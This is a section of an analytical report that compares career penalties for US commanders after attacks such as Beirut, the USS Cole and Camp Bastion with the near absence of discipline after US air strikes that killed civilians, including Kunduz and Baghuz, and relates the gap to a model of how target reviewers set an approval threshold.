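The Stark's captain and tactical weapons officer lost their careers after missing a threat. Officers in charge of other American ships and bases have fared very differently, sometimes after attacks that killed far more people.

| Attack | US deaths | Findings and recommendations | Consequences | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine barracks, Beirut, 1983 | 241 | Long Commission: administrative or disciplinary action against two local commanders and their superiors | No formal punishment | None |
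| Khobar Towers, Saudi Arabia, 1996 | 19 | Downing report: wing commander at fault. Two Air Force inquiries: no action | Blocked promotion for a brigadier general | Review board restored it; Air Force secretary halted this in 2008 |
| USS Cole, Yemen, 2000 | 17 | Navy inquiry: captain skipped some security measures | No formal punishment | Promotion approved in 2002, struck off in 2006 |
| Wanat, Afghanistan, 2008 | 9 | Central Command inquiry: dereliction by company, battalion and brigade commanders | Reprimands for all three | Annulled in 2010 |
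| Outpost Keating, Afghanistan, 2009 | 8 | Administrative investigation: letters for four officers | Penalties for at least two commanders | None known |
| Camp Bastion, Afghanistan, 2012 | 2 | Central Command inquiry: inadequate protection | Early retirement for two major generals | None known |
| Tower 22, Jordan, 2024 | 3 | Army inquiry: failures by the watch crew and base leaders | Undisclosed discipline for four officers | Unknown |

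After each of five of these attacks, at least one officer lost a promotion or received a penalty that the military is not known to have withdrawn. None of the known penalties came from a court-martial. Deadlier attacks did not consistently lead to harsher penalties. The deadliest led to no formal punishment, while two major generals lost their careers over an attack that killed two marines.

Five out of seven is probably higher than the rate for all attacks, because these are the ones that reporters and politicians noticed. A mortar round that kills one soldier at a patrol base seldom leads to a public inquiry. The table also omits some well-known attacks, such as the Kabul airport bombing in 2021 and an Iranian strike on American troops in Kuwait, which the military was still investigating when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on it. A 2020 attack on an airfield at Manda Bay, Kenya,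 which killed three Americans, is also missing from the table but fits the pattern of punishment. The Washington Examiner's *Eight airmen disciplined following inquiry into Manda Bay attack* (2022) reports that the Air Force disciplined eight people even though investigators had found complacency rather than crime.

### Reagan takes the blame for Beirut

On 23 October 1983, a suicide bomber drove a truck into the building at Beirut airport that housed the marines of a peacekeeping force. A commission led by retired admiral Robert Long investigated for the Pentagon. The Long Commission's *Part Ten -- Conclusions and Recommendations* faults the battalion commander for concentrating about 350 people in one building. It also faults his superior, the commander of the whole Marine unit ashore, who had agreed to this and ordered sentries at four posts not to load their weapons.

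The commission judged that this order "emphasized safety over security". The commander presumably wanted to prevent accidental shots and shots at the wrong person, and accepted a higher risk of missing a threat in exchange. Of everything investigators criticised in the seven cases, this order comes closest to a choice between the two errors, and the commission faulted him for his caution.

The commission recommended that the defence secretary take whatever administrative or disciplinary action he thought appropriate against both men and the chain of command above them. President Reagan decided otherwise within days of receiving the report. He said that the local commanders had "already suffered quite enough" and should not be punished for failing to grasp a new kind of threat. He added, "If there is to be blame, it properly rests here in this Office" (Reagan Library, 1983).

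Time's *The Marines draw heavy fire for laxity in the Beirut bombing* reported that a congressional subcommittee had also voted nine to three to accuse the entire chain of command of "very serious errors in judgment". This led to no trials either. The commander of the Marine unit, Timothy Geraghty, retired as a colonel in 1986, according to the Beirut Veterans of America's *Col Timothy J. Geraghty*. His rank is weak evidence of a stalled career, since most colonels never become generals.

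*The Military Justice System and Command Accountability*, a law article prompted by the bombing, presents Reagan's decision as typical. It argues that the military has rarely punished professional dereliction and incompetence since the Second World War, and that this leniency encourages officers to repeat their failures. This is nearly the opposite of the worry that officers are too afraid of being blamed for a missed threat. The Stark's officers lost their careers less than four years after Beirut, so an officer in the late 1980s could have concluded either that missing a threat would go unpunished or that it would end his career.

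### Blocked promotions after Khobar Towers and the Cole

A truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar Towers, a housing complex in Saudi Arabia, on 25 June 1996. The Pentagon asked a retired Army general, Wayne Downing, to investigate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fallout From Khobar Towers*, he blamed the wing commander, Brigadier General Terryl Schwalier, under whom flying and quality of life on base seemed to have taken priority over protection.

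The Air Force disagreed in two inquiries. The first found no grounds for criminal charges. In the second, the Air Force's inspector general and its senior lawyer considered administrative sanctions and proposed none. In *Personal Accountability for Force Protection at Khobar Towers*, Defence Secretary Cohen (1997) accepted the first conclusion but not the second. He found that Schwalier had not adequately assessed the danger, and recommended that President Clinton remove him from the promotion list. The Senate had confirmed Schwalier's promotion to major general three months before the bombing.

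Schwalier retired and spent more than a decade trying to get the promotion back. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Vindication + Vengeance* sides with him completely. It credits him with making 130 security improvements and carrying out 36 of the 39 recommendations in a recent assessment of the base's weak points. The count doesn't show whether the other three would have mattered. The Air Force's board for correcting records called his treatment an injustice and restored the promotion. In March 2008 the Air Force secretary, Michael Wynne, halted the correction, and a federal appeals court later ruled that Schwalier could not challenge the original decision, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Court Denies Schwalier A Second Star* reports.

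Commander Kirk Lippold, captain of the USS Cole, waited about six years for a final decision on his case. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a boat full of explosives attacked the destroyer as it refuelled in Aden, Yemen, killing 17 sailors. Navy investigators found that Lippold had not carried out all 62 of the protective measures that applied. Many of those he skipped were irrelevant to the situation, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account of the inquiry (2001). The commander of the Atlantic Fleet decided against any punishment, and News On 6's *Navy Decides Against Cole Penalty* reported that the head of the Navy, Admiral Vern Clark, would endorse that decision. Clark said publicly that the Navy as a whole had failed to prepare Lippold for what he faced in Aden.

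In 2002 Clark and the Navy secretary approved Lippold's promotion to captain. No final decision followed for four years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The End of the Line?* In 2006 a new Navy secretary, Donald Winter, reviewed the findings and removed Lippold from the promotion list. Winter held that Lippold's actions before the attack had not met the standard expected of a commanding officer, according to MarineLink.

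Neither Schwalier nor Lippold was formally punished. Nobody convicted, fined or demoted them, and denying an officer a promotion does not count as punishment because he has no right to one. Yet each man's career ended over the attack, even though his own service had investigated and decided to take no action. An officer cleared by an inquiry into a missed threat therefore can't be sure his career is safe, because a civilian official can revisit the matter years later without having to prove any offence.

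### Reprimands and forced retirements after attacks in Afghanistan

The Army later cleared officers whom an investigator had found derelict over the attack at Wanat. On 13 July 2008, insurgents attacked a half-built outpost there and killed nine American soldiers. Lieutenant General Richard Natonski, a marine, investigated for Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Army overrules rebuke of officers* reports that he found the company and battalion commanders derelict through neglect in supervising the planning of the outpost. He found the brigade commander derelict through "culpable inefficiency" because he knew too little about the plan.

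These are terms from Article 92, but nobody went to trial. General Charles Campbell began administrative action against the three officers in March 2010. They gave him written information that neither Natonski nor the Army's earlier investigators had received, and he met each of them. By June he had decided that they were neither negligent nor derelict and had acted reasonably in the circumstances, according to the U.S. Army. He annulled the reprimands.

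Campbell may have had better evidence than Natonski. But the Defense Department's inspector general had reviewed Natonski's work and agreed that the brigade commander was derelict, while clearing the division above him. Experienced investigators thus disagreed about whether the same officer had done anything wrong. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that by the time the reprimands arrived, the former battalion commander was deputy commander of the Army's Ranger regiment and the former brigade commander worked on the Joint Staff at the Pentagon.

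Fifteen months after Wanat, about 300 insurgents briefly overran part of Combat Outpost Keating and killed eight soldiers. The investigation found that the base had no tactical or strategic value and that commanders should have done more to strengthen its defences. Accounts of the penalties differ. ABC News' *Camp Keating Officers Disciplined for Attack That Killed 8 U.S. Troops* (2010) describes administrative punishment for two commanders. Military Times calls it non-judicial punishment and says officials would not disclose how many people received it. The full investigation, released in 2011, supports the milder description. According to the Arizona Daily Star, it recommended letters of admonition or reprimand for four officers.

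The harshest known punishments followed a less deadly attack. On 14 September 2012, Taliban gunmen in American uniforms got onto the airfield at Camp Bastion, killed two marines and destroyed six Harrier jets. Major General Charles Gurganus, the top American commander in that part of Afghanistan, did not order a formal investigation, and none began until General James Amos, the head of the Marine Corps, requested one nine months later, The New Zealand Herald reported. Amos then asked Gurganus and Gregg Sturdevant, the general in charge of the aviation unit, to retire. Gurganus also lost a pending promotion, and the Navy secretary gave Sturdevant a letter of reprimand, according to The Hill's *McCain backs Camp Bastion firings*.

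UPI's *Marine generals fired for deadly security lapses in Afghanistan* (2013) reports that no American general had lost a post for negligence after an enemy attack since the Vietnam War. Amos's decision to fire the Marine generals was a warning to later generals, but the gap of some forty years also shows how little risk of dismissal generals had faced before it.

### What a commander answers for

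American military doctrine makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They can delegate authority, but they still answer for the result. After the Beirut barracks bombing, the Long Commission's *Operational Chain of Command* applied this principle to headquarters far from Lebanon. Senior commanders had not inspected or corrected security at the barracks, so the commission treated them as having tacitly approved it.

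An officer can be accountable for an attack without being at fault. In a letter published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lippold accepted that he was accountable for his ship but denied that this made him blameworthy. Amos and Campbell made the same distinction. Amos asked what "a reasonable, prudent commander of the same grade and experience" would have done, according to *Following investigation Marine Corps to relieve two general officers for Camp Bastion*, an article from DVIDS, the military's own news service. Junge (2020) warns in *Leadership and Decision* that the Navy has confused accountability with fault and now risks discarding excellent captains.

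The doctrine alone cannot explain why blame might be heavier for missed threats, because a commander is just as responsible for a strike that kills a family. The difference may come from the kind of evidence investigators find. Bases and ships have written lists of protective measures, such as the Cole's 62 or the 39 recommendations at Khobar Towers. After an attack, an investigator can check the list and will nearly always find something the commander left undone.

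### Bereaved families and Congress

Relatives of the dead have kept attention on some of these cases. The most persistent relative in the Wanat case was David Brostrom, a retired Army officer whose son, a lieutenant, died in the battle. He knew how Army investigations worked and did not accept the first one. He took his complaint to Senator Jim Webb, and their pressure helped bring about the inquiry that Natonski led.

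Besides holding hearings, Congress can affect senior officers' careers because the Senate must confirm their promotions. Schwalier, Lippold and Gurganus were each awaiting a promotion that they then lost, and the wait gave politicians and civilian secretaries an obvious chance to intervene. The dispute over Khobar Towers involved Congress for months and contributed to the early retirement of the Air Force's top general. After the attack on the Cole, some families and a senator wanted Lippold held responsible, according to The Vindicator's *USS COLE Commander says it is wrong to blame him for 2000*. Senator John McCain endorsed the removal of the two generals after Camp Bastion and said the country owed it to the dead and their families to learn from the attack.

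Families who want officers punished do not always succeed. Brostrom saw the Wanat reprimands annulled. After an ambush in Niger killed four American soldiers in 2017, relatives were angry that senior officers had received only disciplinary letters. Good Morning America reported that one officer's reprimand did not end his career and that he was said to be in line for promotion.

In both cases the families wanted investigators to look higher up the chain of command. This pressure puts colonels and generals at greater risk of blame for a missed threat but does little to draw attention to an analyst. It may also help to explain why missed threats and wrongful strikes draw unequal blame, since the relatives of foreign civilians killed in a strike have no senator to represent them.

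### Analysts and commanders

In these cases, the intelligence staff and watch crews who received signs of an attack and did not act on them have mostly escaped punishment. They are the closest counterparts to a target reviewer, who decides whether to believe information about a possible enemy but does not choose where troops sleep or how many guards stand at the gate.

After the Beirut bombing, the Long Commission found that the Marine commander had received a large volume of warnings but not the timely, specific intelligence he needed. It recommended a new centre for combining intelligence and a review of how the government recruits human sources, but it did not recommend disciplining any analyst. It found the commanders at fault, although it acknowledged that many specific warnings had come to nothing and that this had affected their decisions.

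After the Khobar Towers bombing, the chairman of the House committee that oversees the military spoke of "intelligence failures", and the wing commander lost his promotion. After the attack on the Cole, the fleet commander's comments implied, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, that the regional headquarters had failed to give the ship adequate information and warnings. Yet in 2006 The Vindicator described Lippold, the ship's commander, as the first military officer or civilian official whom the Bush administration had held accountable for failing to prevent a terrorist attack. That administration had been in office on 11 September 2001. At Keating, there were intelligence reports that the enemy was planning a major assault, and Star Tribune's *Key Findings of the Report* lists the failure to analyse them among the commanders' faults.

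Tower 22 may be the exception. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at this small American base in Jordan, near the Syrian border. According to a detailed account of the Army's investigation in Stars and Stripes (2025), the base received a report shortly after 4 a.m. that a channel linked to local militias had posted about plans for a drone attack. The second-in-command told the watch crew to "stay vigilant". At 5:31 an unknown object approaching from the south appeared on the watch crew's screen while they were following an American drone with their best camera as it landed. The explosion came four minutes later.

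The crew told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone. They had noticed two objects, which they judged to be birds or too distant to matter. The investigators blamed them for a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". This is much like blaming a reviewer for a rejection, because the crew had looked at an ambiguous contact and wrongly decided it was harmless.

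It is less clear whether anyone was punished for that judgement. The Army told one of the bereaved families that four officers faced discipline, but has not published their names, posts or penalties. An enlisted leader ran the night shift, so the person in charge of the screens was not one of the four. They may have been the officers who organised the watch. The investigators also criticised those officers for poor training, inadequate drills and a crew that "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down the base's requests for a weapon that could shoot down drones and for a better radar. The published findings do not identify who refused.

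If people who misjudge a warning usually escape punishment, the personal penalty for wrongly rejecting a target, *M*, could be far smaller than the careers of Brindel and Gurganus suggest. In the invented example used earlier, reviewers were punished for 30% of the attacks that investigators traced to a rejection. Suppose the figure is 2%, with everything else unchanged. When 5% of wrongly rejected targets lead to a traced attack, *M* drops from 1.5 to 0.1 and the approval threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.91, which would make the reviewer very cautious about approving. But the reviewer's caution depends on their own guess at the figure, and a captain on a targeting staff who hears that two generals were sacked may not ask what their jobs were.

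These cases are also hard to use as evidence about targeting, because nearly everything investigators wanted the punished commanders to have done was harmless to civilians. They could have posted more guards, moved people out of one building or, at Tower 22, sounded an alarm that would have disturbed people's sleep. An officer who fears the same punishment can take those precautions without firing at anyone.

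Commanders' fear of a missed threat could still influence reviewers indirectly. In Afghanistan, commanders responsible for protecting outposts could also call for air strikes around them. A general worried about another Bastion might press the staff to approve more targets and treat every rejection as a nuisance. In the formula, that pressure is *R*, the penalty for any rejection, and it lowers the threshold even if nobody would trace an attack to the reviewer. None of the inquiries into these seven attacks describes a commander who did this, but they were meant to establish why the defences had failed, so investigators had little reason to look for it.

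## US strikes that killed civilians: what the investigation files show

After an American air strike, the military often has to determine whether it killed any civilians before it can consider who was at fault, and many inquiries end at that first step. Investigators of an attack on an American base can start with the question of fault because they already know that the attack happened and who died.

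*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 civilian casualty assessments that the New York Times obtained through freedom of information requests and lawsuits. The assessments cover strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, during the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS).

| Outcome | Assessments |
|---|---|
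| Obtained by the newspaper | 1,311 |
| Civilian harm judged more likely than not ("credible") | 216 |
| Full investigation recommended | At most 25 |
| "Possible violation" of the rules of engagement | 1 |
| Wrongdoing found or discipline recorded | 0 |

The single possible violation was a breach of the procedure for identifying a target.

After five of the seven attacks on American bases and ships compared earlier, at least one officer lost a promotion or received a lasting penalty. Comparing that figure directly with zero out of 1,311 would be unfair, because those seven attacks were notorious, whereas the assessments include every vague allegation that reached the military from social media.

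Not all of the 216 credible cases were wrongful strikes as defined here. In more than half, civilians entered the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft. According to the military's own records, someone had mistaken civilians for fighters in only 4% of cases, or about nine. Nine cases without a punishment are weak evidence, because even if commanders punished someone after a quarter of such strikes, nine in a row would pass without any punishment about one time in thirteen. In another fifth of the cases, the military had failed to notice civilians. Including those brings the total to about fifty, which makes a punishment rate much above 5% hard to believe.

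The military has probably undercounted its misidentifications. Khan visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others, and found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents she examined on the ground. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, had warned in a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff that an undercount was likely, because few American troops were there to find out who had died.

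### Other studies of the files

The military examined some earlier cases more thoroughly. *In Search of Answers* (2020), a joint study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, covers 228 military investigations from 2002 to 2015 into reports that US forces had harmed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria. Most were 15-6 inquiries. Even so, investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in only 21.5% of the cases and visited the site in 16%, according to *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, the research team's summary in Just Security. The investigators rarely explained these gaps, and commanders and legal reviewers accepted their conclusions anyway.

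*In Search of Answers* (Mahanty 2020), an article that shares its title with the study Mahanty co-wrote, describes an investigation that did find an error. On 15 June 2008, Naiz Mohamed and his son were digging an irrigation ditch beside a road in eastern Afghanistan. An American company commander thought they were planting a bomb and authorised warning shots. Neither of them reacted, and two minutes later the commander ordered his soldiers to shoot to kill, and Mohamed died.

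The inquiry took 40 days and produced a report of more than 92 pages. The senior officer who reviewed it called the death unnecessary. He wrote that the company commander had not confirmed an enemy threat and could have kept checking without putting his troops at unacceptable risk. Nobody suspected a crime, and Mahanty mentions no penalty. The company commander risked an error either way, since a real bomb might have killed the next patrol. His superior thought he had decided too quickly, but apparently treated this as a lesson rather than an offence.

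Congress later ordered an outside review of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the review, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), and interviewed more than 80 officials, military staff and aid workers. RAND found that the military applied a higher standard than it advertised when deciding whether to accept a report of civilian deaths, which suggests that a probability just above one half was not enough for assessors. Investigations varied so much in detail that comparing causes was difficult. The people involved in a strike often never saw the results of the investigation, so even a critical report might not have changed what they expected to happen after the next mistake.

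Hathaway and Khan used the same assessments as the New York Times, but asked who was legally responsible. They distinguish a person who recklessly carries out a bad strike from an organisation that keeps carrying out bad strikes because nobody fixes its records, its video coverage or its estimates. In the second case, they argue, no single person is clearly responsible for the defect, so it persists.

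These studies are not fully independent, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among unconnected researchers would. Khan reported the newspaper investigation and co-wrote the legal article. Lewis, one of her sources, co-wrote the RAND review. That review still described considerable weaknesses, even though the Pentagon paid for it and checked it before publication.

### What the files leave out

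Civilian casualty assessments are unlikely to name anyone at fault, because the forms don't require it. Khan found that they had no specific boxes for the factors behind a fatal error.

Discipline may also be recorded elsewhere. A commander could reprimand an analyst months after an assessment closed without anyone adding the letter to the file. Recommendations of discipline are most likely to appear in full investigations, but according to Hathaway and Khan, Central Command, which ran the air campaign, told the newspaper's lawyers that it could not find many of them. In 2023 Khan checked a court index of 130 records and found that material was missing or incomplete for 68 incidents. In January 2024, Central Command identified about 580 more pages that she had requested but it had never processed.

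The 1,311 assessments are fewer than half of the at least 2,866 that the military wrote, and they exclude Afghanistan. Starting in late 2019, Khan filed eight requests for records, some on Afghanistan, and had received no records by September 2021, when she sued, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Khan v. US Department of Defense*. The zero in the table therefore doesn't rule out penalties for strikes in Afghanistan.

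Many strikes have no investigation file. Aircraft film the aftermath of a strike to check whether the weapon worked, but Hathaway and Khan found that nobody was routinely assigned to look for dead civilians in the footage. Such a search usually began only after someone alleged a death. According to The Nation (2024), the 2020 study found that most civilian casualty incidents were not investigated.

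A more serious problem for testing the approval threshold is that every file concerns a strike that took place. The archive would not include a case in which a reviewer rejected a target and was reprimanded when it later attacked. The files can therefore give a rough idea of *W*, the personal penalty for approving a wrong target, but they contain no information about *M*, the penalty for rejecting a genuine one.

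### How an inquiry ends without fault

Under current Pentagon rules, a report of civilian harm goes through an initial review, in which staff check whether American forces were operating at that place and time. If they were, an assessment follows, and a commander may order an administrative investigation in place of the assessment or in addition to it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*, published after the 2026 Minab strike, explains this sequence. Inquiries during the campaign against ISIS followed a similar sequence and could end at any point.

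Many reports failed at the first check. More than half of those the military dismissed as not credible failed because staff could find no matching strike in their logs or found too many possible matches. About another quarter lacked details such as a specific location. But the logs contained serious errors. Hathaway and Khan found that one officer had noted that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes". For a strike 11 kilometres north of Raqqa in Syria, the military gave out coordinates more than 100 kilometres south-east of the city.

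The military dismissed some reports of civilian deaths out of ignorance of local life. After reports that a strike had killed mourners at a funeral in Mosul, Iraq, an officer searched the logs for strikes on the nearest cemetery, found none and closed the case. A video attached to the report showed the entrance to a house. Muslim families rarely hold funerals at cemeteries, and this one had gathered at home. Khan later established that 11 people had died there.

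If staff did find a matching strike, they usually turned to the military's own video, which was often short and could not show people under roofs or rubble. On 6 January 2017, a strike on a supposed headquarters for foreign fighters in Mosul killed 16 civilians. The assessor saw no dead civilians in the 82 seconds of footage available and judged the report not credible. The military admitted the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the New York Times. An earlier internal Pentagon study of cases in Afghanistan found that in 90% of them, initial assessments from the air had missed civilian casualties that ground forces later discovered, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020).

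Sometimes the military dismissed reports of civilian deaths because it had no video. It closed a report of 12 deaths in the Syrian town of al-Bab because it had neither footage nor chat logs for three strikes in the area. Its public statement said that there was too little information, without mentioning that the military's own records were missing. An officer asked repeatedly for video of a strike in Mosul and finally received footage that showed civilians caught in the blast. He wrote that without it he would have found insufficient evidence. An analyst who recorded strikes told Khan that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else".

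Survivors could have filled many of these gaps, but investigators visited a strike site in one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, said investigators might be unable to reach people in hostile territory. Hathaway and Khan reply that if unguarded reporters could gather such evidence, the world's best-resourced military could too. The comparison is a little unfair because reporters made some of their visits years after the strikes, but phone interviews would have avoided much of the danger.

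Even a finding that civilians had died usually led to no further action. In November 2016 an American task force bombed what it believed was an explosives factory in a Syrian village. Analysts later found no sign of explosives and concluded that the site was more likely a cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds. A child was among the people who had fled the buildings. The review contradicted nearly all the intelligence behind the strike but did not recommend further investigation. The task force continued to call the gin a legitimate target because ISIS reportedly controlled most of Syria's cotton production.

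When there was a full investigation, the unit that had carried out the strike sometimes conducted it. In July 2016 a task force bombed three supposed staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. It then investigated itself, concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters, and found no negligence or wrongdoing. When Khan went there in 2018, survivors told her that the buildings were houses where villagers had sheltered every night for a month. She documented more than 120 civilian deaths.

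The number of people involved in each strike makes fault even harder to assign. Most strikes were the work of "strike cells", remote operations rooms that brought together pilots, camera operators, intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and others. In February 2017 one such team was looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb in Mosul. A coordinator picked out a car whose windows seemed to be covered. He or she saw no armour on it but still identified it and the car behind it as bombs. An officer with authority over the target approved the strike, which killed seven people, including a couple and their two children in the first car. The video showed bystanders on the pavement, but nobody mentioned them in the team's chat before the strike. The coordinator and the approving officer could each point to the other's part in the decision.

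An investigator who does look for fault will usually ask whether each person acted reasonably on the information available at the time. If each person relied on the one before, all of them may pass this test even though the final decision was badly wrong. Khan concludes that the military considered a strike acceptable, however many civilians it killed, as long as the right people had weighed and approved it in the right order. A former senior official in the campaign called the procedures a "psychological veneer" that let the people involved tell themselves they had done what they needed to do.

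Procedures count against officers after a missed threat but protect them after a wrongful strike. The captain of the USS Cole had a list of 62 protective measures, and investigators held the ones he had skipped against him. Officers in a strike cell also had a list of steps, and having completed it was a defence. The difference may be partly because they had completed their list and the captain had not.

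### Penalties after the Kunduz hospital strike

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, belonging to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 staff and patients. General John Campbell, the American commander in the country, told a Senate committee that his forces had struck the hospital by mistake. President Obama telephoned the charity's president, Joanne Liu, to apologise. Liu responded publicly that it was unacceptable to brush aside the killing of staff and patients as a mistake.

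In April 2016 the military announced that it was disciplining sixteen service members over the Kunduz strike, more than it is known to have punished after any of the attacks on American bases and ships described earlier. The case is clear evidence that American personnel can face consequences for killing civilians by mistake.

All sixteen penalties were administrative, a category that ranges from a counselling session to a career-ending reprimand, so the number of people punished does not show how severe the punishments were. The military brought no criminal charges because its investigators had found a combination of human error and equipment failure, and had found that neither the aircrew nor the special forces directing them knew the building was a hospital. The published summary said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

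John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of charges "simply put, inexplicable" and cited precedents for prosecuting recklessness or negligence, including under American military law. Three other lawyers, Sarah Knuckey, Anjli Parrin and Keerthana Nimmala, asked the government to explain what legal test it had applied. Legal scholar Alex Whiting thought there could have been a war crime if recklessness was enough to establish one, but his clearest example was a commander who had time to reflect and did not care whether the target was civilian. Hathaway and Khan include Kunduz among possible cases of individual recklessness, but qualify its inclusion with "perhaps".

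Kunduz probably led to so many penalties because the victims included employees of an international charity that could put pressure on the military, which foreign victims usually cannot do. The charity had won the Nobel Peace Prize and could reach a president by telephone. It also knew the exact location and time of the attack, so the military could not dismiss its report for lack of detail. The building's legal status probably mattered too, since hospitals have special protection in war. The death toll cannot explain the penalties, because Tokhar was deadlier by Khan's count and its investigators found nobody at fault.

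### Baghuz: a strike reviewed three years later

On 18 March 2019, ISIS fighters making their last stand in the Syrian town of Baghuz attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces, a US-allied militia, which asked for air support. The American ground commander received confirmation that there were no civilians in the area and authorised the strikes. An F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd that a drone had been filming, and then a jet dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on people trying to escape. On a secure chat, one analyst asked who had dropped the bomb, and another answered, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

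The ground unit that had called in the strikes also assessed the civilian casualties. According to newspaper reports recounted in *Towards Accountability* (Ramming Chappell, 2024), an Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime, but the military did not open an investigation in response. Coalition forces bulldozed the site. The public learned of the strikes only in November 2021, from the New York Times.

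Central Command then acknowledged about 80 deaths, counting 16 of the dead as fighters and four as civilians. It did not classify the other 60 as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS territory sometimes took up arms. The Pentagon ordered a new inquiry, led by General Michael Garrett. In findings released in May 2022, he criticised the handling of the first review but found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. Nobody was disciplined. The Pentagon released a two-page summary and kept the full report secret.

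Investigators of the Kunduz and Baghuz strikes accepted that the people responsible had not known whom they were hitting, and found procedural failures in both cases. Yet sixteen people received penalties over Kunduz and none over Baghuz. One possible reason is that the Baghuz strike supported allies under attack, and a senior Pentagon official blamed faulty intelligence from those allies. The victims at Baghuz were also living among the last ISIS holdouts and had no organisation like Médecins Sans Frontières to speak for them. Finally, investigators examined Kunduz while the attack was still in the news, whereas the public did not hear of Baghuz until more than two and a half years after the strike.

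The lawyer's warning is the most worrying part for anyone who hopes reviewers' doubts will be heard, because someone with the right training noticed and reported the problem and the system still failed to respond. Other lawyers who read about the case may have concluded that raising an alarm achieves little. That would give them less reason to object to a doubtful target, even if nobody feared punishment for a missed threat.

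### The defence of honest mistakes

Urban defended the lack of discipline on principle. He said that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, "is not, in and of itself, a cause for disciplinary actions" under the law of armed conflict. This argument has merit. Many of the military personnel in these files had incomplete information and little time, and ISIS fighters hid among civilians. Punishing someone for an error that a careful person would also have made seems unjust and would not prevent similar errors.

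However, Urban's principle covers less than his wording suggests. American military discipline extends beyond violations of the law of armed conflict. Ordinary neglect is enough for a conviction under Article 92, and commanders can issue reprimands without proving any offence. The military penalised sixteen people after Kunduz, though by its own account their errors were unintentional. It is also doubtful that some of these strikes relied on the "best available information". For each of two supposed ISIS headquarters in Tabqa, Syria, planners relied on a single report that was months old and had at most two minutes of video. The file on the first building warned that there was "insufficient" evidence that only ISIS used it. The planners could have watched the buildings for longer, because commanders had deliberately delayed the strikes until allied forces advanced.

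Another defence is that punishment would lead people to hide mistakes. The military depends heavily on its own people to report civilian deaths. Mahanty found that internal reports had prompted 60.5% of the investigations in the 2020 study, and accounted for 88% of the incidents that the military accepted as credible in the ISIS campaign from 2015 to 2017. This is hard to reconcile with Khan's finding that about 37% of credible allegations could be traced to earlier work on the ground by journalists or aid groups, though her files cover only part of the campaign. Officers told Mahanty's team that even the word "investigation" could have a chilling effect, and that troops resented it when someone in a quiet office second-guessed a decision they had made in minutes. The RAND team likewise found that investigations carried a stigma of wrongdoing.

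If pilots lose their careers for admitting mistakes, others will probably admit fewer, but leniency has not produced full candour either. Mahanty cites a 2013 survey of American personnel in Iraq in which only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian. Some investigators in the 2020 study suspected that troops had falsified the first report to conceal possible harm. Loyalty to comrades may keep people silent whatever the penalty. Mahanty proposes making inquiries routine, so that people see them as a way to learn and to clear the innocent. His research team also knew of guidance that valued investigations partly because they could exonerate service members.

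Hathaway and Khan also suggest that the military may be reluctant to punish bad strikes because it fears that people would then fail to act when they should. If so, commanders believe that more blame for wrongful strikes would make people hold back. By the same reasoning, too little blame should make people strike too readily. But Hathaway and Khan are guessing at the military's motives, and they cite no evidence that punishment had either effect. They also doubt that caution would do much harm, because research in Iraq suggests that civilians see armed forces that harm them carelessly as less legitimate, which hurts the military effort.

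### Why reviewers approved the wrong targets

When punishment for a wrongful strike is less likely, less fear of a missed threat is enough to sway a self-interested reviewer. In the invented example, reviewers were punished for 1% of wrongful strikes, and the approval threshold was 0.87 when 0.5% of wrongly rejected targets led to a traced attack. If the punishment rate is 0.1% instead, *W* falls from 1 to 0.1 and, with *M* still at 0.15, the threshold drops to 0.40. The files are compatible with a rate that low but are too incomplete to establish it.

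Guilt can make *W* larger than punishments alone would. The former official who spoke of a psychological veneer told Khan he had come home anguished by what he had seen and started therapy.

The published accounts of these files attribute bad strikes mainly to causes other than fear of blame. Khan found repeated references to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for what one already believes. Analysts mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters. Drones were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, and some checks for civilians lasted as little as 11 seconds. None of the cases described includes an officer who approved a strike for fear of being blamed for letting an attacker go. An officer with that fear would have had little reason to write it down, so the lack of such cases is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

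At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance as in urgent ones. If fear of missing a threat were the main cause, misidentification should be more common in urgent strikes, where an attack may come within minutes of a decision to hold fire and investigators can trace it to whoever made that decision. Khan did not choose the sites at random, and urgent strikes have other problems that should increase errors. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that this fear was the main cause.

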